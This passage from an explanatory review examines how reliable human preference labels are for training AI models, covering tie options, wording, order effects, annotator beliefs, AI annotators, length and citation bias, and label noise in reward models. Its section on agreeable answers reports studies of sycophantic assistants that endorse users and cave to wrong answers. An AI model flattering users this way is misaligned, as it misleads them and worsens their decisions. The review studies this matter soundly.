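$$P(A) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

where $\nu$ sets how readily people declare ties. Suppose $\nu = 1$ and the gap is $\ln 3$, about 1.1. People then choose A 52% of the time, B 17% of the time and a tie 30% of the time. Among those who pick a side, A still wins by three to one. Throwing away the ties leaves the estimated gap unchanged, although it discards evidence that the responses were close.

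Now suppose the developer forces a choice, and people who would have declared a tie choose at random. A gets 67% of the choices, about two to one, and the estimated gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.73, but the ranking is still right. The distortion is worse if people break ties in the same way. Suppose two responses are equally good, and a third of people would choose the longer one, a third would choose the shorter one, and a third would declare a tie. If everyone in the last group picks the longer response when forced to choose, it wins two-thirds of the time.

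Offering a tie has a drawback, because it gives annotators an easy way to avoid thinking. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) studied a similar option, "no opinion", in nine survey experiments. People chose it more often when they put in little effort or were further into the questionnaire. Leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time. A tie can therefore mean that an annotator sees no difference or that they didn't look for one. A developer could separate these by offering "about equally good" and "I can't tell" as different answers.

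### Rewording the material people judge

Ghafouri and colleagues examined wording in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent requests in different words, and checked how the same person rated both. In 16.7% of cases the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. That is 47 of 281 comparisons, and the three pairs gave quite different results:

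| Subject of the two prompts | People | Average harm rating, each wording | Ratings over 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 90 | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 100 | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large differences to wording. For the security prompts, the averages hardly differ, so any effect of wording must have raised some people's ratings about as much as it lowered others'. Ordinary inconsistency would produce the same pattern. If each rating contained a random error with a standard deviation of 17 points, about a fifth of the pairs would differ by over 30 points even if wording had no effect. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so we can't tell the two explanations apart. The Goldman Sachs prompts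 are also a weak test, since almost everyone found both harmless.

The reactor prompts are better evidence, because the average fell by 15 points. But one version is a question about how to increase the reaction rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is about how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably see sabotage in the first and reckless management in the second, although one researcher decided that the two were equivalent.

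Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people using two reworded pairs of harm prompts, and ratings for one pair shifted by a statistically significant amount. The survey is too small to estimate how common such shifts are. Its results are also hard to reconcile, because the average shift was 17.7 points but only two participants (about 13%) changed either pair of ratings by 15 points or more.

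All of these results concern the wording of the item, and the question to the annotator stayed the same. They suggest that a harm rating can depend on how a user phrases a request. They don't show what happens when a developer rewrites the annotators' instructions, and nobody in these studies chose between two responses.

### Rewording the question

A developer can ask which response is better or which is worse. With two options and no ties, both questions should reveal the same preference. Eldar Shafir (1993) thought they would not, because people look for reasons to accept an option when choosing and reasons against it when rejecting. One of his scenarios described a custody case between two parents. The first was average in every way. The second had a close relationship with the child and a high income, but also health problems and a lot of work travel. Of the people asked who should get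 custody, 64% picked the second parent, and so did 55% of those asked who should be denied it.

If the wording made no difference, those percentages would add up to 100. But when Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated Shafir's eight problems with 1,026 people, they found no overall effect. The wording could matter when an annotator compares a bland AI response with one that has a brilliant section and a serious error, but there is no good reason to expect a large effect from asking which response is worse.

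Some reward models do respond to a similar change in wording. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The models separated positive words more sharply than negative ones, and this pattern reversed when the question was negative. The researchers compare this with framing effects in people, but they tested only models and changed the user's prompt, not the annotator's instructions.

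*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on annotation questions. Participants first learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game, in which the vehicle lost a point for every move, gained a point for every coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination. They then watched pairs of short paths and judged them.

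Suppose people compare two clips of a vehicle, both of which end before it reaches its destination. In the first, it collects two coins but wanders away from the destination. In the second, it collects nothing but heads straight there. The first clip has more points, but the second shows better decisions. Anyone training an algorithm on these choices has to assume which of the two people are judging. They might assume it is partial return (the points within the clip) or regret (the amount by which the vehicle's decisions fall short of the best available ones).

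Three groups of nine people saw different questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes moved choices towards partial return by a small but statistically significant amount. The question about decision-making moved them towards regret, but by so little that chance could explain it. In a follow-up where some moves sent the vehicle to a random place, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to weigh the expected outcome as well as the points, but the question unintentionally moved choices significantly towards regret.

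Stronger interventions changed people's choices more clearly, whether they displayed each path's partial return or regret on the screen or trained people to calculate it. Because every group learned the same scoring rules, this supports the view that the instrument can change how people express a fixed goal. The evidence on wording alone is weaker. The statistical tests treated labels as separate observations, although each group had only nine people.

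Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that partial return and regret largely coincide for a single chatbot reply. The distinction could affect training for longer tasks. For example, one coding agent might guess at a repair and happen to succeed, while another diagnoses the fault but runs out of time. The questions "Which did better?" and "Which worked better?" sound alike, but an annotator could easily take one to be about the result and the other about the method.

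### Position, sequence and tiredness

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was best. The pair on the far right got 40% of the choices and the one on the far left got 12%, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

Annotators comparing two different texts have more to base a choice on, and their data show no consistent preference for one side. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. But they also scored the first responses higher when they judged them separately, so the researchers attribute the difference to quality. Bansal and colleagues' annotators chose the first response in 32% of pairs and the second in 37%, a difference that chance could easily produce across 500 pairs. Position could still affect choices when annotators see little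 difference between the responses, as with the stockings.

The order of questions can matter too. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Christoph Kern and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to five versions of a task in which they labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. All five versions used the same definitions. One version asked about both on a single screen. Others asked about them on successive screens, or asked one question about a whole set of tweets before asking the other.

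The share of tweets that people labelled as offensive or as hate speech varied between the versions. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the 44,900 ratings, reports a standard deviation across versions of 3.3 percentage points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Asking about both together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, possibly because someone who has just marked a tweet as hate speech sees no need to call it offensive as well.

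These figures are overall shares, so they can hide changes in individual labels. If one version leads people to label 100 more tweets of one kind and 100 fewer of another, the total stays the same. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Jacob Beck, Stephanie Eckman and colleagues (2024) found that people's judgements changed with the order of the tweets. An annotator who has just read ten vicious tweets may find a rude one mild. A good AI response could likewise seem mediocre after ten excellent ones, although a direct comparison gives the annotator a second response to judge against.

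Tiredness is another possible cause of changes over a session, but there is little direct evidence on how it affects pairwise labels. In one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, people learned to calculate either partial return or regret in one game and then judged paths in another. Those who learned regret, the harder calculation, found it more difficult to concentrate, and their choices did not become more consistent with regret. The researchers suspect fatigue, which is plausible, but regret may simply have been too hard to apply in the new game.

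### What annotators believe about the AI

Annotators may also disagree because they differ in how well they expect the system they are training to perform. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. If two people both want the car to arrive quickly and safely, the one who thinks it drives perfectly will prefer the short road, while the one who expects it to make mistakes will prefer the long one.

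A simple version of their model shows how far this can go. Let arriving by the cliff road be worth 1, a crash be worth −1 and the safe road be worth 0. If an annotator thinks the car will succeed with probability $q$, the cliff road has an expected value of

$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

and the annotator chooses it with probability $\sigma(2q-1)$. With $q = 0.8$ they choose it 65% of the time, and with $q = 0.3$ they choose it 40% of the time. A reward model that ignores beliefs would treat this as a difference in what the annotators value.

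In a human study, Dandekar and colleagues found that priming people with a different view of an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. They also argue that annotators should not assume, as some standard theories do, that the agent will behave perfectly. If a trained car will still make mistakes, labels that favour a cliff road can lead it to drive off the edge. Annotators should ideally have an accurate belief about what the agent will be able to do after training, but this is hard to give them because the developer may not know either.

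People may also change their behaviour because they know they are training an AI. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool (2024) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI to make proposals rejected more unfair offers, at their own expense, even when they would never face the AI they had trained. They continued to reject more unfair offers in a later session, when the researchers said that the answers would no longer train anything.

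An annotator might similarly choose the reply they think an AI ought to give over the one they would enjoy reading. This distorts the labels if the developer wants to measure private taste. But if annotators are supposed to decide how the system should behave, the developer wants exactly this judgement, and hiding the purpose of the task would make the labels worse. The experiment can't show how large the effect is in ordinary annotation, where annotators give up nothing by choosing one reply over another.

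### What randomisation removes

Developers can deal with some of these effects by randomising the presentation. Suppose an annotator has a fixed tendency to choose the response on the left:

$$P(A) = \sigma(d + \lambda s)$$

Here $d$ is the true score gap, $s$ is 1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the tendency to choose the response on the left. If A always appears on the left, the estimated gap is too large by $\lambda$. If A's side is random, position favors neither response on average.

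Randomising which side each response appears on still leaves the estimated gap between them too small. With a true gap of 1.1 and a mild tendency to choose the left response ($\lambda = 0.5$), A wins 83% of the time on the left and 65% on the right. The average of 74% implies a gap of 1.04, which is nearly correct. With a strong tendency ($\lambda = 2$), the estimated gap falls to 0.50. The better response still comes out ahead, but the preference looks much weaker than it is. Recording which side each response was on lets the developer estimate $\lambda$ and correct for it.

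Randomisation can't remove an effect that is tied to the content of the responses or common to every annotator:

| Effect | What randomising does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to choose one side | Gives both responses the same advantage on average | Smaller estimated gaps |
| Influence of earlier pairs | Spreads it across the dataset | Extra noise |
| Tiredness | Spreads it across the dataset | Any shortcut that tired people share, such as choosing the longer response |
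| Question wording | Averages over the wordings | The decision about which question to ask |
| Scores, choices or ties | Averages over the formats | The decision about which format suits the purpose |
| Knowing that labels train an AI | Nothing, if every annotator knows | The whole effect |

Averaging answers across wordings is useful only if the wordings are meant to ask the same thing. In the driving game, a dataset that mixed questions about outcomes with questions about decisions would not give a clear measure of either. The developer would do better to keep the two sets of answers separate and check whether they differ.

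### Do AI annotators avoid these effects?

An AI annotator doesn't get tired, and a developer can easily show it every pair in both orders. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. Ties made up 47% of about 42,000 comparisons. The prompt allowed only two answers, so all of these ties appear to come from the order changing the model's choice.

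Newer models are steadier. Casu and colleagues had six of them judge pairs of answers and asked for each verdict twice without changing anything, a baseline that most experiments with people lack. Depending on the model, the two verdicts matched 81% to 97% of the time. The researchers then made changes such as swapping the order, adding a fake majority opinion or planting a fallacy in the better answer. The appropriate response was usually to keep the same verdict, and the models responded appropriately 74% to 88% of the time. The least steady model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed about 26% of these tests, but it also changed 19% of its verdicts when nothing had changed.

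In September 2026, Reiter and colleagues compared people and models more directly by giving the 3,000 tweets from Kern's experiment to seven language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4. They kept the definitions fixed but varied whether the model labelled hate speech and offensive language together or separately, whether it was given one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

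Repeating the same design gave a median kappa of 0.91, while changing the design lowered it to 0.76. Across models and designs, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Showing six tweets at once raised that share for three models and lowered it for four, so no single correction would work for all of them.

People's labels depended less on the design. For a fair comparison, Reiter and colleagues used only the six designs that didn't ask for confidence, since the human versions hadn't asked for it either:

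| Label | Spread across human versions | Spread across model designs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points | 1.4 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points | 1.9 |

The ratios are approximate because the human and model versions were not identical. Different people also worked on each human version, so some of the human spread comes from differences between annotators rather than from the design. The humans and models both classified single tweets, a task that may be more or less sensitive to design than choosing between two responses.

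Asking about hate speech and offensive language together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that the models called offensive by 2.7 points. So a developer who has tested a set of questions on people would need to test it again before giving it to a model.

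## Do the responses people prefer help them more?

A preference label can stay the same through every change of format and wording and still be a poor guide to what helps a user. Criterion validity is how well a measurement predicts an outcome it ought to predict. If developers treat preference labels as a measure of usefulness, the responses people choose should solve more of their problems than the ones they reject.

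A perfectly repeatable label can still fail this test. If an annotator always picks the response with more headings, and headings have nothing to do with how useful a response is, the chosen response will be the more useful one only half the time.

### Choosing a plan, then following one

*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can pick what will help them. A language model wrote two plans for each of 150 multi-step maths problems and 150 multi-step trivia questions. The plans were step-by-step instructions that didn't give away the answer. Most of the 126 participants first picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. They then had to follow one of the two plans, assigned at random, using a calculator or web search. The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

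The researchers asked participants to predict their own success, so the results don't depend on how each person interpreted "helpful". A third of participants skipped the comparison and did about as well as the rest, which suggests that comparing the plans didn't affect success.

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because the first attempt would reveal the answer. The researchers therefore had to compare different people, and a plan can look good just because skilled people happened to get it. They corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of each task together:

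$$P(\text{user } j \text{ succeeds with plan } i) = \sigma\big(a_i(s_j - b_i)\big)$$

Here $s_j$ is the user's skill, $b_i$ is how hard the question is with that plan, and $a_i$ is how sharply success depends on skill.

Suppose $a_i = 1$ for both plans, and the difficulty is 0.5 with plan A and −0.5 with plan B. Someone of average skill ($s_j = 0$) succeeds 38% of the time with A and 62% with B, so B is the better plan. But if A goes to people with a skill of 1 and B to people with a skill of −1, the success rates are 62% for A and 38% for B, so A looks better in the raw results. The model can correct for this because it also uses those people's results on other questions.

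The researchers counted a plan as more helpful if it made people more likely to get the answer right on the first try, faster when they did, or both. Simpler measures, such as average accuracy, led to the same conclusions.

### Did people pick the more helpful plan?

The researchers checked how often the majority's preferred plan was the more helpful one, and did the same for several AI systems. Guessing would score 50%:

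| What picked the plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' preferences | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o's preferences | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent that followed the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

With 150 questions of each kind, chance could easily explain both of the participants' figures. Inconsistent choices are unlikely to be the main problem, because each question had about 19 comparisons and a majority vote should have removed much of the noise.

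The measure of helpfulness was noisier, since participants tried each plan only about seven times on average. If equally skilled people succeeded 80% of the time with one plan and 70% with the other, the better plan would be ahead after seven attempts at each only about 67% of the time, counting ties as half, so someone who always picked the better plan would score only about 67%.

More generally, suppose people pick the truly better plan with probability $p$, and the helpfulness measure identifies it with probability $h$. If their errors are unrelated, the two agree at a rate of

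$$ph + (1-p)(1-h)$$

The participants scored 54% on average. This means they picked the better plan about 55% of the time if $h$ is 0.9, or a little over 60% of the time if $h$ is 0.67. Their judgement may therefore have been somewhat better than their score suggests.

Balepur and colleagues report that five runs of their statistical model agreed perfectly on which plan was more helpful. All five runs used the same attempts, so this doesn't show that attempts by new participants would give the same result. They also report a clear gap in success between the better and worse plans, but they sorted the plans by those same results, which would create a gap even between identical plans. Still, the agent's 62.7% on trivia would be unlikely if the helpfulness measure were pure noise.

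Another test, which doesn't require knowing which plan was better, compared people who happened to receive the plan they had preferred with people who received the one they had rejected. The two groups rarely differed in accuracy or speed. This counts against the idea that people know what works for them personally even when the majority is wrong. The test could have missed an advantage of a few percentage points, and if many pairs of plans were about equally useful, no way of choosing could have helped much. In either case, the preferences contained little information about success.

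Preferences partly reflected how the plans looked. Participants preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. They also liked trivia plans that repeated words from the question and maths plans with a repetitive vocabulary, which may have looked orderly. Five such features explained 12% of the variation in preference for maths and 14% for trivia. The same features explained none of the variation in helpfulness for maths and about 5% for trivia, where shorter plans did help.

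The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. One maths problem concerned a basketball player's scoring over 15 games. Most people preferred the plan that added up totals for the whole season before dividing, possibly because that method is familiar. Only 30% of those who followed it got the right answer, while everyone who followed the plan to work out the figures for a single game did. In a trivia question, people preferred a plan to search for a director's "biggest box office hit" over one to search for "major films". Five people typed the more exciting phrase into the search tool and reached an irrelevant page.

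Correct instructions weren't always helpful either. Among 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, most happened because someone carried out a correct step badly. One person had to multiply a price by the number of letters in "Jessica" and counted six instead of seven. An automatic check of the plan's correctness would miss these mistakes.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Annotators usually judge a response without acting on it, so they may not discover its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score 900 responses from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group checked each one for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the prompt lowered it much less.

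People may not mind factual errors much, or they may not notice them. The researchers' other experiments suggest that failing to notice is at least part of the explanation. In one, they showed annotators a response that the same AI model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to say that it contained factual errors and contradicted itself, neither of which depends on the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgement of specific qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. So even when annotators score accuracy and relevance separately, their accuracy scores may partly reflect relevance.

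The researchers also instructed models to answer in different tones. They checked a sample of the responses themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers':

| Tone of the responses | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, while the researchers found the most in them. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each tone and knew what they were testing, so their error rates are rough estimates. But the crowdworkers had instructions to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, and many evidently didn't do so thoroughly. They earned 60 pence per pair at a median of over £13 an hour, which implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses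 for several kinds of error.

These were ratings of 2023 models. More recent evidence suggests that accuracy matters a good deal when people choose. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a study of users' choices between responses, judged accuracy had the largest effect of the features examined, mostly because users avoided the least accurate responses. This is compatible with Hosking and colleagues' findings, since users can reject an obviously bad answer and still miss a subtle error in a confident one.

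### Agreeable answers

People can also prefer an answer because it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants either imagined being in a dispute or discussed one from their own lives. The AI either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

People rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the AI again. They also became more convinced that they were right, and were 10–28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an endorsing one.

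In one experiment the researchers also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on quality ratings, so people seem to have been responding to the agreement itself, not just to friendliness.

Whether the agreeable replies harmed people depends on who was at fault. In the imagined disputes, online readers had judged that the person was in the wrong, so an apology was arguably the better outcome. Nobody had made that judgement about the real disputes, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. No participants saw a neutral reply, so the agreeable replies' higher ratings may partly reflect a dislike of criticism. Each person rated only one kind of reply instead of choosing between two.

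In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them may have wanted company more than advice, in which case their choice was sensible, but a developer would be wrong to treat it as evidence that the advice was better.

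People don't always rate a more flattering assistant higher. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four assistants, which were the same model given different instructions. The "objective" assistant, told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, scored 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the others for respect and satisfaction on five-point scales. But the two deliberately flattering assistants were rated no higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one was already quite agreeable.

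In a separate test with a simulated user who kept pushing wrong answers, the objective assistant, which people disliked, ended up correct 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%. Yet when another 198 people used the assistants for the easy task of improving emails, the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably. Developers can't assume that either a model's score on an accuracy test or people's approval predicts how much it helps users.

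### Length, formatting and citations

Public voting sites provide much larger datasets, in which users put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. On the best known of them, Chatbot Arena, the ranking of models changed when the organisers adjusted for length and formatting, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported. Arena, as the project is now called, found that length was the dominant style factor. The adjustment adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

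$$P(A) = \sigma(m_A - m_B + cz)$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the strengths of the two AI models, $z$ is how much longer answer A is than answer B, and $c$ is how strongly voters favour length. The estimated strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

A positive $c$ doesn't prove that voters are superficial, because longer answers often contain more useful material. More recent figures have the same problem. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses more than 137,000 votes from a French voting site. In conversations with only one question, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. In longer conversations, the odds were only 7%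 higher. Voters may rely less on formatting after using a model for longer, but the two kinds of conversation also differ in other ways.

Citations show more clearly how an answer can look better supported than it is. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users voted on about 12,000 pairs of answers from models that could search the web. The researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported the claims in a sample of the answers. In the voting model, the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported a claim and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Users seem to have given irrelevant citations nearly as much credit as supporting ones. The analysis is correlational, so irrelevant citations might have been common in answers that people liked for other reasons.

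Experts appear to be less swayed by length. In *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers to scientific questions, the length coefficient was 0.141, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 on three general voting sites. The researchers also preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 12,249 of these expert comparisons. After adjustment for citations, unique content and the models that wrote the answers, length no longer had a significant effect. The experts slightly preferred answers with fewer citations drawn from a wider range of sources. This suggests that some of the apparent preference for length is a preference for other things that long answers tend to have.

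### When liking is the outcome

A user who asks for a birthday poem or a greeting in the right tone wants something they like, so it makes little sense to ask whether the response they like best also helps them more. LMSYS argues that style is part of preference because how a model says something matters as well as what it says. Balepur and colleagues also accept that preferences matter, and warn that training only on helpfulness could be paternalistic.

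There is good evidence that some stylistic preferences are real tastes. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) finds that people who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave less credit for length in others. Tastes also vary between users, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimates that 46% dislike emoji and 9% prefer shorter responses. Developers therefore shouldn't treat every effect of length or emoji on preference labels as an error.

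Even on matters of taste, an annotator's label can lack criterion validity when it is meant to predict what someone else will like. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts judge 100 pairs of answers, and the experts agreed with the original user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of the disagreement comes from ordinary inconsistency, but the experts also couldn't know exactly what the user had wanted. The user's own choice is better evidence of the user's taste than an annotator's choice.

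Style and substance are also hard to judge separately. A confident tone may be pleasant to read, but in Hosking and colleagues' experiment it also made people less likely to notice factual errors. A developer who uses preferences to choose the tone still needs to check accuracy another way.

### What would measuring the outcome cost?

Some tasks have an outcome that developers can measure fairly directly, while for others it would take months or may not exist:

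| Task | Possible outcome | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a maths or trivia question | Whether the user gets it right, and how fast | Needs many attempts per response |
| Programming | Whether the user ends up with working code | Tests can miss faults |
| Improving an email | A grade from someone who doesn't know which AI helped | The grades need validating too |
| Advice about a quarrel | What the user does and how the relationship fares | Slow, private, and people disagree about what counts as a good result |
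| A poem or a joke | Whether the user likes it | None beyond asking the right person |

Balepur and colleagues spent $4,000, or about 91 cents per attempt. That understates the cost, because some participants received course credit instead of money. The 91 cents is close to Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more for a human preference label, but a single attempt provides much less information about which of two responses is better. If one plan works 80% of the time and the other 70%, each needs about 100 attempts for a 95% chance that the better plan has the higher success rate. Comparing one pair this way would cost about $180.

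An AI agent could make the attempts more cheaply than people. On trivia questions, the GPT-4o agent's success was a somewhat better predictor of which plan helped people than their own preferences were. But the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that GPT-4o got wrong without a plan. A current model would probably solve most of them with either plan, so its success would be weak evidence of which plan helps a person more.

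Developers can also save money by testing only whether preferred responses help more on average. They can give each user one response at random and combine the results across many different pairs. If the true success rates were 80% with preferred responses and 70% with rejected ones, about 300 attempts with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. This would show whether the labels predict usefulness overall, but not which response in a particular pair is better.

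## What do invalid labels do to a reward model?

Random errors in the labels, such as a click on the wrong button, make preferences look weaker than they are. Systematic errors, such as a shared habit of picking the longer response, can lead the reward model to score the worse response higher.

### Random errors shrink the gap

Suppose people choose response A over response B with probability $P$, but each label has a chance $e$ of recording the opposite choice. The share of labels that favour A is then

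$$P' = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

When $P$ is 75% and the error rate $e$ is 0.2, 65% of the labels favour A. The gap in a Bradley–Terry fit falls from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still scores higher, as it would at any error rate below one half.

Guessing has the same effect. If 40% of annotators have no view and choose at random, the labels look the same as they would if everyone had a view and 20% of the labels were wrong.

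Errors shrink strong preferences more than weak ones:

| Share preferring A | True gap | Share of labels for A with 20% reversed | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

At this error rate A can't get more than 80% of the labels, so the fitted gap can't exceed $\ln 4$, about 1.39. A response that almost everyone prefers therefore looks only slightly better than one that 90% prefer.

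Smaller gaps weaken the next stage of training. With the penalty $\tau$ at 0.1, for example, the odds of the better response grow by a factor of about 490 instead of 59,049. The developer can lower $\tau$ to compensate, but no single value works for every gap, because the gaps haven't all shrunk by the same proportion. Random errors also make labelling more expensive, since finding out which response people prefer takes more labels, roughly three times as many in the 75% example.

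### Systematic errors can reverse the order

Suppose the shorter of two responses is better, with a lead of 0.5 in log-odds, so that 62% of people would choose it on its merits. Something about the instrument, such as its format or a shortcut that tired annotators share, adds 0.8 to the log-odds of choosing the longer response. The shorter response then trails by 0.3, and only 43% choose it.

Reversing 20% of the labels at random would have left the shorter response with 57%. The two kinds of error therefore move the vote to almost the same distance from an even split, but on opposite sides of it. As labels accumulate, the chance that the majority picks the better response goes in opposite directions:

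| Number of labels | 20% reversed at random | Bonus of 0.8 for length |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 69% | 31% |
| 101 | 93% | 7% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Confidence intervals don't reveal invalid labels, because they account for the uncertainty from having a limited number of labels and assume that the labels are valid. Liu, Shi and Sun explain that the standard error of a Bradley–Terry estimate shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. With 100 labels, the 95% interval for the shorter response's lead would typically run from about −0.70 to 0.10, and with 10,000 labels from about −0.34 to −0.26. Neither interval contains the true value of 0.5.

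A systematic error can even make a reward model look more accurate. Suppose the shorter response leads by 0.5 in half the pairs and the longer one leads by 0.5 in the other half. On labels without the length bonus, a perfect reward model would predict 62% of the choices. With the bonus, annotators pick the longer response 57% of the time in the first half and 79% in the second, so a model that always scores the longer response higher predicts 68% of the choices. That is six points higher, although this model ranks half the pairs wrongly. Testing it on new labels from the same instrument would not reveal the problem, because those labels contain the same bonus.

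Wu recounts a similar but accidental case, in which a scoring bug affected UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI-generated ratings. The corrected ratings favoured a different response in nearly half of the examples, and people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu trained two reward models on the roughly 161,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF to see how much random label error they could tolerate. The models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with two billion. Wu reversed between 0% and 50% of the training labels at random, repeated each run with several random seeds, and tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels.

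The average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of the labels were wrong in the smaller model's training data, and when 32.6% were wrong in the larger model's. Accuracy fell much less. The smaller model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance, a loss of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

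The formula for random errors predicts much of the halving, which Wu describes as a loss of half the reward signal. A gap of 1.1 should halve when 23% of labels are wrong, and a gap of 3 when 15% are. The smaller model's gap halved at an error rate within that range. The larger model's gap halved at 32.6%, which is harder to explain because an exact fit at that rate should keep no more than about 35% of any gap. The model may not have reached its best fit after a single pass through the data. Wu suggests that larger models tolerate more errors, which is possible, but the two models also have different architectures.

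The loss of accuracy looks small only when the test labels are clean, and a developer's test labels normally come from the same annotators as the training labels. The smaller model's accuracy fell from about 67% to about 63% when 30% of its training labels were reversed. If 30% of the test labels had been wrong too, its measured accuracy would have been about 55%. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that the task was hard. Wu found that statistical tests could detect even a 10% error rate, but they did so by comparing models trained on corrupted and clean labels, so they also require clean labels.

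Random errors changed how the model ranked responses as well as shrinking the scores. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% reversed, it ordered 20% differently. Some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between a response's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random reversals don't favour long responses, so the new labels didn't add a reward for length. More likely, length is an easy pattern for a network to learn, and the network still learns it when noise hides subtler patterns. If so, random errors in the labels can cause a systematic error in the reward model.

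### Close calls and clear cases

In another experiment, Wu reversed 30% of the labels, selecting pairs by their score margins. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left most of the signal intact, but reversing those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. In the second case, the smaller model disagreed with the original on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as when half of all labels were reversed at random (44%).

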